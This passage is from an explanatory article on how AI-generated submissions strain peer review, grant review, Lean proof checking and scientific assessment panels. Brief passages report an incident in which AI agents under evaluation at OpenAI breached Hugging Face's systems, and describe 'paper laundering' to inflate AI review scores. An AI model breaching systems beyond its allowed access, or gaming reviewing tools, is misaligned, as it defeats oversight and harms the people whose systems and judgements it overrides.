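| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors desk-rejected 62% of the papers with scores above 30% and 43% of the rest, a gap of 19 percentage points, although the article's text gives it as nearly 30. Timing partly explains the difference in invitations. Of the 144 top-band papers sent to reviewers, 46 had no recorded rejection or invitation, presumably because many were recent and still under review. Among reviewed papers with a recorded outcome, 15% in the top band and 23% in the lowest received an invitation.

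The low success rate does not show that using AI makes a given paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the editors' decisions. People with weaker papers may rely on AI more. Either way, the editors have to read the papers. Editors desk-rejected teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language much more often than other teams, and the study found no sign that AI improved these teams' chances.

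The evidence on writing quality is weaker. The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on Flesch Reading Ease than the average in January 2021. That score depends only on word and sentence length, so technical vocabulary lowers it whether or not the argument is clear. On other measures the AI-written abstracts did better, with less hedging, fewer passive verbs and more specific detail.

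*Organization Science* coped by recruiting more volunteers. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, which kept the load per deputy editor and reviewer roughly steady and reduced it for some senior editors. Some deputy editors still handle over 250 manuscripts a year. Few published papers show signs of AI writing, so screening still seems to work with about twice as many editors.

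### When AI help shortens the queue

Journals could also use AI to speed up each review. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model when this would work. They treat acceptance by a journal as a certificate with two parts. Technical validation means the work is correct, consistent or reproducible, and AI can do a growing share of this checking. Editorial endorsement means accountable experts consider the work original and significant.

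Their first result concerns what the certificate rewards. Authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. In the simplest version of the model, a journal encourages more substantive work than a platform that only runs AI checks if

t < κ / ρ

where t is the weight that reviewers give to presentation relative to substance, κ is the cost of presentation, and ρ measures how strongly the two compete for an author's time. When AI makes polish cheaper, κ falls and the condition becomes harder to meet, even if reviewers behave exactly as before.

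Reviewers may also rely more on polish, because in the model abler authors produce more of both polish and substance. In one numerical example, a fall in κ from 0.005 to 0.004 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, while the reviewers' weight on presentation rises from 0.28 to 0.46. The journal then gets less substantive work from authors than the AI platform does. Bichler and Gopal stress that this reversal requires unusual conditions, in which presentation takes far less effort than substance. They suggest that review forms ask about a paper's contribution and evidence before asking for an overall verdict.

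The second result concerns capacity. As in the queueing formula from the first section, the average time in review depends on the gap between the number of papers that reviewers can handle and the number that reach them. For small changes, and with reviews as thorough as before, AI shortens the wait only if the net capacity gain, Λ, is positive. With Bichler and Gopal's terms grouped together,

Λ = C + S − N

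where C is the number of extra papers that reviewers can handle because each takes less time, S is the number that better AI screening removes before review, and N is the number of additional submissions that get past the screens.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and each needs 4 hours of reviewing, or 4,000 hours in total. AI cuts the time to 3 hours per paper, but submissions rise to 1,400. The journal now needs 4,200 hours, so its reviewers are busier even though each review is a quarter shorter. The original 4,000 hours would cover 1,333 papers. C is therefore 333 and N is 400, and without any screening the journal is 67 papers short. If submissions grew by 42%, as at *Organization Science*, the time per paper would have to fall by 30% to keep total reviewing time from rising.

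In this model, journals receive more papers because the technology that helps reviewers also makes papers easier to write, not because review has become quicker. Better screening discourages some of these submissions by lowering their chance of reaching a reviewer.

The most useful kind of screening depends on what journals receive. A check for errors or fabricated data stops flawed papers but lets through papers that are correct and trivial. If three trivial papers arrive for every flawed one, a tool that catches an extra 10% of the trivial papers removes three times as many submissions as one that catches an extra 10% of the flawed papers. But judging significance is much harder to automate. The model also assumes that the triage tool never rejects a worthwhile paper and that the supply of human attention is fixed. The second assumption is reasonable for a sudden surge in submissions but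 not for a journal that can recruit more editors.

### An AI review that authors can answer

*Management Science*, another leading journal, received 5,735 submissions in 2025, 22% more than the year before. The journal has published *Fighting Fire with Fire*, in which Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) propose giving every submission a structured AI review before any human reviewer reads it.

The journal would choose what the AI assesses, such as clarity, completeness of reporting or the soundness of the methods, and would not let it recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors would then have a short time to withdraw the paper or attach a response to the criticisms, but they could not revise the paper at this stage. Human reviewers would receive the manuscript, the AI review and the response, and would concentrate on originality and importance.

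Bhargava and colleagues model the benefit as a smaller error in the editor's estimate of a paper's quality. If m reviewers each give the AI review a weight w, the variance of that error is

w²A + (1 − w)²B / m

where A is the error variance of the AI review and B is that of one reviewer's independent judgement. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because everyone has read the same AI review and shares its mistakes.

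In Bhargava and colleagues' main example, three reviewers without AI produce a variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who spend the same total time and give a fifth of the weight to a rather inaccurate AI review produce 0.463. They attribute the improvement partly to the extra time each remaining reviewer has. Their formula suggests otherwise, since keeping all three reviewers and adding the AI review would give 0.385. The improvement comes from adding another opinion, and dropping a reviewer loses most of it.

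The capacity gain depends heavily on whether the AI review makes reviewers faster. With the somewhat better AI from one of their other examples, and again two reviewers instead of three, the formula implies that the journal could keep the same accuracy as before with about 18% less reviewing time if the reviewers worked at their usual pace. The journal could then handle 22% more submissions, or one year's growth at *Management Science*. If the AI review also made each hour of reviewing 28% more productive, as the example assumes, the saving would be about 36%. Nobody has measured this productivity gain for the proposed workflow. The model also leaves out the editors' time, which matters at a journal that desk-rejects about half of its submissions, as *Organization Science* does.

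### Confidentiality, uniform judgements and accountability

Several journals restrict AI in reviewing because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot may be giving unpublished work to a company that stores it. Bhargava and colleagues propose running the AI review on secure systems that the journal controls. This would protect manuscripts better, but reviewers could still use their own tools. Bhargava and colleagues expect fewer reviewers to do so once the journal provides a good AI review, but admit that this would not stop everyone. Authors would also have to trust the journal's system, because every submission would go through it.

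AI reviews tend to resemble one another. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that this "hivemind effect" removes the variety of opinion that peer review exists to collect. They also raised papers' AI review scores by having an LLM rewrite the text, which they call "paper laundering". Wilder, in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, worries that researchers will eventually tailor their papers to a few models that favor similar work.

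Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI use, and the heavily AI-written ones cover a narrower range of topics. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews written with AI focused more on theory and less on data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the editor rejected the paper. Editors may be ignoring them, in which case a reviewer who relies on AI takes up a place on the panel without adding much capacity.

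Bhargava and colleagues answer that private AI use already makes reviewers' errors alike, and that editors cannot see this happening. A journal that supplied the AI review itself could withhold it from randomly chosen reviewers and measure how much it influences the others. That is a good reason to run a trial, though the trial would detect uniform judgements without preventing them.

The accountability objection is about blurred responsibility. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it. Under the *Management Science* proposal, human reviewers and editors stay responsible for every decision. But people often defer to a machine even when they are formally in charge. Bhargava and colleagues cite experiments by Liel and Zalmanson in which participants frequently accepted wrong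 AI recommendations on tasks they could do perfectly alone. They did so partly because they felt uncomfortable contradicting a tool that an institution had approved, and a journal's official AI review would have the same kind of approval.

The authors' right of reply is the best safeguard in the proposal, since authors know the paper best and can point out the AI's mistakes before a reviewer relies on them. But it also gives reviewers two more documents to read. Authors can have an LLM write the reply, so replies may become long without becoming more informative.

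*Management Science* published two commentaries with the proposal. *The Sound We Haven't Heard Before* doubts that volume is such a serious threat to the journal, because experts quickly tire of derivative work and the journal charges non-members a submission fee. Experts still have to read part of a paper to see that it is derivative, so this argument is stronger on quality than on workload. *Don't Build a Better Fax Machine* suggests publishing every submission and letting the research community judge it in public afterwards, with AI agents helping people find papers worth reading. That would eliminate the journal's queue, but each reader would have to decide what to trust.

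### More human evaluation in "Peer Review 2027"

A group of social science editors who met in Florence to compare possible futures for peer review reached a different view of where AI belongs. *Peer Review 2027* (Munger, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting scenarios. The editors judged each by whether it was desirable and whether it would be stable, meaning that individual researchers would have no strong reason to break its rules.

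According to Munger's summary, a system that restricts authors' use of AI fails the second test. Rules against plagiarism work because an editor can show the copied passage. AI use rarely leaves such clear proof, and an author who breaks the restrictions can produce more papers than one who follows them. The group therefore favours letting authors use AI while the profession puts much more human effort, money and prestige into evaluation. Reviewers would face stricter limits on AI than authors, though journals could use it for defined tasks such as rerunning a paper's code.

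Both proposals leave judgements of originality to people. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes reducing the hours each paper needs, while *Peer Review 2027* mainly proposes increasing the hours available. In the example above, reviewing 1,400 papers at the old rate of 4 hours each would take 5,600 hours, 40% more than before. *Organization Science* shows that a prestigious journal can recruit on that scale, at least among editors. Journals may not all be able to do so at once, because they draw on the same pool of researchers.

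The group's objection to restricting authors also applies to the stricter rule for reviewers. Reviewers have a reason to save time, and editors cannot easily prove that a reviewer used AI. Many reviewers in the ICML experiment used an LLM despite a complete ban. The plan therefore depends on giving researchers a good reason to review carefully, which journals cannot do without the universities that hire and promote them.

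Munger expects journals may still need to make submission somewhat harder again. He mentions submission fees, with exemptions for poorer authors, and caps on submissions per author, which the group does not yet endorse. The *Organization Science* task force raises similar options, including fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review at once. Such a fee would charge heavy submitters for some of the work they create for reviewers, but it could also penalise a productive researcher whose papers are all good.

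### A cap on grant applications at the NIH

Research funders face the same problem because they also rely on working scientists to review other scientists' applications. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, capped the number of applications each investigator could submit. In its July notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It argued that large numbers of applications from one person could unfairly strain its review process.

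Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those with several principal investigators, but not training or conference grants. In the notice setting the limit, NIH also said it will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas.

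The notice explains the reason for the cap but doesn't estimate how much work it would save reviewers. It says that investigators who average more than six applications a year submit a relatively small share of the total. The cap therefore probably saves little work directly, and it mainly guards against extreme cases. Cutting one person from 40 applications to six removes 34. But if AI leads 1,000 other investigators to submit four applications a year instead of two, NIH receives 2,000 more, all within the cap.

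Comparing application numbers before and after the cap would not reliably show its effect, because a federal government shutdown began less than a week after the rule took effect and disrupted NIH's deadlines and review meetings until mid-November.

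## Mathematics: proofs that computers can check

AI has reduced the work of writing a submission to a conference, journal or funder much more than the work of checking one. In mathematics, a computer can take over part of the checking. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a program can verify every step. OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math use a program called Lean to check such proofs. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow, but in 2026 AI agents began to produce millions of lines of them.

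### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even involves four steps.

1. Someone writes the definition: a whole number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k.
2. Someone writes the statement: for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
3. A person or an AI writes the proof. If m = j + j and n = k + k, then m + n = (j + k) + (j + k), so m + n fits the definition.
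4. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted or from a few basic assumptions called axioms.

The kernel rejects a proof if any step fails, so a proof that passes is as sound from an unreliable AI as from a famous mathematician. An AI review of a paper, by contrast, is only as good as the AI. Checking is also fast. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one recent checker gets through the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

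The guarantee fails if the kernel has a serious bug. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof only because of such a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it also passed an outdated version of a second, independently written checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

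Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche's developer, Breitner, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

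### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a version that Lean could check, as the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the software that coordinated the work. The software kept all the theorems in one tree, so dozens of agents could work on different branches at once.

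The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena, Buzzard writes that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code. He could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura adds that the current method of rechecking proofs with additional kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

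Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification lists all of them: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly 2,900 lines per page, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

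The work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The published proof was wrong but the theorem is true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and Axiom's team proved it a different way. Human checking had missed the error, but the classification still holds.

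### Checking that the computer proved the right thing

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, notes that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it.

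A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone formalised the theorem only for n = 3, Lean would accept a valid proof of that weaker statement, and its approval would look the same.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for an expert to read and compare with the original. Anthropic also ran a program called a comparator, which confirmed that this statement matched the one already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

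That evidence covers some errors better than others. If a faulty definition left a real sporadic group off the list, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would only weaken the statement, which could still be provable. People therefore still need to read the definitions, but that is far less work than reading 15,000 pages, and a definition that later projects reuse needs to be read only once.

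Readers also have to check which result the code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics papers. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of these, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume it did. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

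### The Unique Games proof and human understanding

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any fast general method for doing this to exist.

The proof came with Lean code, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody understood it or the other proofs the day after the release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. It relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece together one component's basic properties from claims scattered across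 the text.

About four weeks later, Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Khot, other leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra, and had given two talks on it. Aaronson writes in *Podcast about the Topic* that she probably understands it as well as anyone. A computer can check the formal proof without this work, but researchers need the ideas behind a proof to simplify it or solve further problems. Experts can't spend a month on each of 700 papers, so they have to choose which ones are worth understanding.

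Even before AI, people could verify a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. Fortnow thinks critics of OpenAI's papers forget how unclear human proofs often are. He gave up on fully understanding several famous results and trusted other people who had read them. He adds that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help.

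These are good reasons not to treat unreadable proofs as a new problem, though OpenAI's release made the problem much larger. The difficult proofs Fortnow mentions appeared over decades, so specialists had time to absorb and simplify them.

### Conference rules that test the authors' understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for 2027 that focus on whether authors understand their own papers. Its 99-member programme committee argues in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people solve important open problems without knowing the field or why the problem matters. The committee worries about having too many papers to discuss properly, about mediocre work from people unfamiliar with its standards, and about speakers who cannot answer basic questions. It adopted five policies as an experiment:

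- **Five papers per author.** This is meant to keep the number of submissions low enough for proper discussion. ICLR allows 20.
- **Named authors.** The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest.
- **Public submissions.** Authors have a reason to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts, and reviewers can give a paper to an LLM without breaching confidentiality.
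- **A video for each paper.** An author must appear on camera and explain the work, usually for 20 to 30 minutes.
- **AI for everyone.** Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but should disclose how. Reviewers must still make their own judgements.

Submissions surged despite the limit. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The list STOC published in November has 1,665. There might have been even more without the rules, but nobody can measure that from one year's total. As with the NIH's cap, the total can grow while everyone stays within the limit.

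The video is a better-targeted form of friction because an author who understands a paper can record a simple talk fairly quickly, while someone who generated it with a few prompts first has to learn what it says. The talk works as a signal, as a tailored cover letter once did.

It also takes reviewers little time. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is mainly evaluating the paper. Two similar papers could also have different outcomes because a reviewer watched the video for one and not the other.

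Fortnow raises several objections in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). The videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. The cap could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers. Compulsory publication may lead authors to hold back early results they hope to extend, since others could build on them first. Fortnow welcomes the return of authors' names, which STOC removed from submissions in 2023, but reviewers may again favour well-known researchers.

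In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026), the blog's co-author, questions the disclosure rule. Gasarch argues that authors have no reason to lie if disclosure does not affect the decision, but then it is unclear what anyone should do with the information. Reviewers should look for errors in every paper anyway. The information could be used to measure how AI changes the field, but that would not help a reviewer decide on a particular paper.

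STOC plans to send authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules improved the selection. The committee did not require formal proofs. Such a requirement could save reviewers from checking long arguments, but they would still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting, and the authors might still be unable to explain it.

### Counting only three recent works in hiring

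Conference caps don't change researchers' reasons to publish as much as they can. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has proposed changing those reasons through hiring. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand this work, for example in a technical talk at a blackboard.

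In the simple model of demand, this lowers V, the value of producing one more paper. A fourth recent paper would help a candidate only if it were better than one of the other three. Departments can also test understanding more easily than a conference can, because they interview only a few people for each job.

Fortnow thinks these guidelines are reasonable, but he is not convinced that a short list of papers will be read carefully. When he was a department chair, he asked each candidate for only one paper, and he is not sure that his colleagues always read it. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so even three papers may not show what a candidate contributed. Disclosures of AI use may become misleading once careers depend on them, and many recommendation letters now appear to be AI-generated. Departments could use AI to interview candidates about their work,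 but Fortnow suspects they would be uncomfortable with that.

The cut-off date also favours people with longer careers. Someone who published ten papers before July 2026 can present all of them plus three new ones, while a student who started later can present only three. The proposal would have little effect if only a few departments adopted it, because researchers would still need long publication lists for other jobs, grants and promotions.

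## Scientific panels: summarising a literature that grows faster than the report

Most ministers and officials do not read the research on climate change or AI. They rely on scientific assessments, in which a panel of experts reads the research and sets out what it supports, where experts disagree and what nobody knows yet. The papers that crowd journals and conferences therefore reach these panels a little later. Unlike journals, panels also risk publishing a report that is partly out of date by the time anyone reads it.

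### How a panel makes an assessment

Large assessments follow roughly the same steps:

1. Governments or another sponsor agree on the questions.
2. The panel recruits authors, usually with a balance of disciplines and regions.
3. The authors read the literature and write drafts. They ignore papers that appear after a cut-off date, so that every chapter uses the same evidence and reviewers have a fixed text to check.
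4. Outside experts, and often governments, comment on the drafts, and the authors revise them.
5. The authors, or the governments as well, approve the final text.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, shows how much work it takes to summarise a growing literature. According to its fact sheets, its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 papers and drew 78,007 review comments. The equivalent 2013 report cited about 9,200 papers and drew 54,677 comments, so citations grew by about half in eight years and comments by 43%. At ten minutes per comment, dealing with the 2021 comments would have taken 13,000 hours, or about 56 hours per author. The cut-off for new papers was the end of January 2021, so the report was already six months behind the literature when it came out in August.

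### The IPCC's long cycle

Governments help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Each cycle produces three main reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Each typically runs to thousands of pages (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). Climate Analytics (2025) calculates that the current cycle would last about 6.5 years under the schedule the IPCC proposed in 2025, much like the two before it. The IPCC chose authors for the new reports only in August 2025, so they could not start work until about two years after the previous cycle ended in 2023.

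Governments still haven't agreed when the IPCC's AR7 reports should come out. They failed to settle the timeline at six meetings in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed on a budget for 2027 at a virtual session in December but put off the timeline again.

One group of countries wants all three reports in time for the "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in late 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options under discussion in October. Two would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028, while the slowest would take until July 2029. But the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and none of the options would deliver more than the first report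 by then.

The other group wants more time. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the group's concerns include the burden on poorer countries of reviewing several reports in quick succession, and whether researchers have time to fill gaps in the literature. Climate Analytics (2024) responds to the second concern by arguing that climate research is growing exponentially, so there is more than enough science to assess. But more papers do not fill the gaps if most of them cover the same well-studied regions, and they add to the burden on poorer countries, since a government with three climate specialists has more to read. The dispute is mainly about politics and staff time, so faster reading by AI would not settle it.

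### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

A simple formula shows why AI needs a shorter cycle. If the total literature on a subject doubles every D years, and a report stopped taking in papers L years ago, the share of the literature that it has missed is

1 − 2^(−L/D)

If a field's literature doubles every five years, a report with a cut-off six months before publication misses 7% of it on the day the report appears and 62% when its successor replaces it six and a half years later. In a field that doubles every year, a report with the same delay misses 29% on the first day and 65% after one year. A yearly report in the fast field is therefore about as outdated at the end of its life as a 6.5-year report in the slow one. These figures count all papers equally, which understates how outdated AI reports become, because a measurement of rainfall stays useful much longer than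 a measurement of what AI can do.

The International AI Safety Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and an interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the second edition, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. It came out on 3 February 2026 with over 100 contributors, 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The IPCC's 2021 report had about ten times as many references.

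Even a yearly report proved too slow, so the team published two shorter "Key Updates" between the two editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered risk management and technical safeguards. The team said it did this because significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks, an explanation the AI institute Mila reproduces.

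Statements about AI can quickly go out of date. In January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later, the report's leaders wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, that millions of people used them every day. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, was 19% in the month of the first report. It had reached 88% by 2026, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a new UN body.

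The UN report also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure for task length is 3.3 to 8 times too low after a year. A Key Update after six months would reduce the error to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, which is still large. Giving the rate of change with the latest figure helps more, because readers can then adjust the figure themselves as long as the trend continues.

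### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must synthesise existing research in one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. It can also write thematic briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military AI.

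More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. By December it had published three main documents:

- a preliminary report in July, covering subjects from AI capabilities to human rights
- a brief on 21 September about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models
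- a brief in November on how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI, as described in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*

The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

The panel wrote its first report in three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report shows signs of haste. Its disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous", and its reference list includes the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice.

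The text was also soon out of date. In July the panel listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among AI's remaining limitations. In August, Anthropic's agents completed their computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The panel's statement may still hold for many kinds of work, since those agents could use Lean to check every step. But a minister who read it in September would have had a poor idea of what AI agents could do.

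The September brief reached governments within about three months of the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Accepting less scrutiny in return for speed is reasonable for one well-documented event, but it would be riskier for a contested question such as AI's effect on jobs, where the answer depends on how the panel weighs conflicting studies.

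### Living reviews and AI screening

A panel could also keep one document current instead of replacing it every year. Medical researchers already do this for narrower questions. In a systematic review, they follow a written protocol to answer a question such as whether a drug reduces deaths. They search databases, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and extract the results. If the studies are similar enough, they combine them into one estimate, a step called meta-analysis. In a living systematic review, the team repeats the search at regular intervals, often every month, and updates the estimate when new studies qualify. This keeps moving the cut-off date forward, but the work never ends, so the team needs permanent staff or methods that take less labour.

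LLMs may reduce the work needed for systematic reviews. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao and colleagues compared their system, otto-SR, with the usual practice of having two people do each step.

| | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies correctly included | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
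| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search finds 5,000 papers, of which 50 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about two of the 50, and the human reviewers about nine. Otto-SR would wrongly include 104 papers and the humans 94. Wrong inclusions matter less than missed studies because somebody can remove them later, while missed studies are usually never found. Extraction is the weaker step. At 93.1% accuracy, about one value in 14 is wrong, and one misplaced decimal point can distort a meta-analysis.

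Cao and colleagues also used the system to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful medical reviews. This took two days, and they estimate that the same work would normally take 12 person-years. After the update, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. The models behind otto-SR are now well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

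Medical trials are unusually easy to process this way because they report similar outcomes in similar formats. An assessment of climate policy or AI risk has to weigh laboratory tests, economic models and case studies that do not fit into one table. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI may have cut the literature-screening workload by roughly 60% in some settings, a figure that appears to come from a 2024 study in the *Journal of Dentistry*. But screening is only part of the work. If it takes 30% of the hours in a review, a 60% cut saves 18% of the total. It does not reduce the hours that authors spend answering comments or that governments spend negotiating the summary.

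### Fabricated papers and selective evidence

Faster screening could also let bad evidence in faster. The damage that one fabricated study can do depends on how many honest ones surround it. A meta-analysis usually takes a weighted average,

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where x is the effect that each study found and w is its weight, which is larger for more precise studies. Suppose a fabricated study reports an effect of 0.5, the true effect is zero and all studies have equal weight. Alongside nine honest studies that find no effect, it raises the average to 0.05. Alongside only two, it raises the average to 0.17.

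Real cases follow this pattern. Xu and colleagues (2025), in the medical journal *BMJ*, repeated 3,902 meta-analyses that included trials that journals later retracted. Leaving those trials out reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the analyses and changed the statistical significance of the result in 16%. The changes were larger where there were few other studies. These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, and journals retract papers for honest errors as well as for fraud. But the figures leave out undetected fabricated trials.

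There is less evidence of damage from AI-written papers. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider and colleagues searched for stock phrases that ChatGPT leaves in a text, such as a remark about its last knowledge update. They found 139 papers with undisclosed and probably deceptive use of ChatGPT, but only 19 were in journals that the main academic databases index. A careful systematic review would therefore not find most of them, while a chatbot that searches the open web might. The method finds only papers that still contain the phrases, so the count is a minimum. An AI-written text can also report genuine research, and AI-text detectors cannot show whether the data are real.

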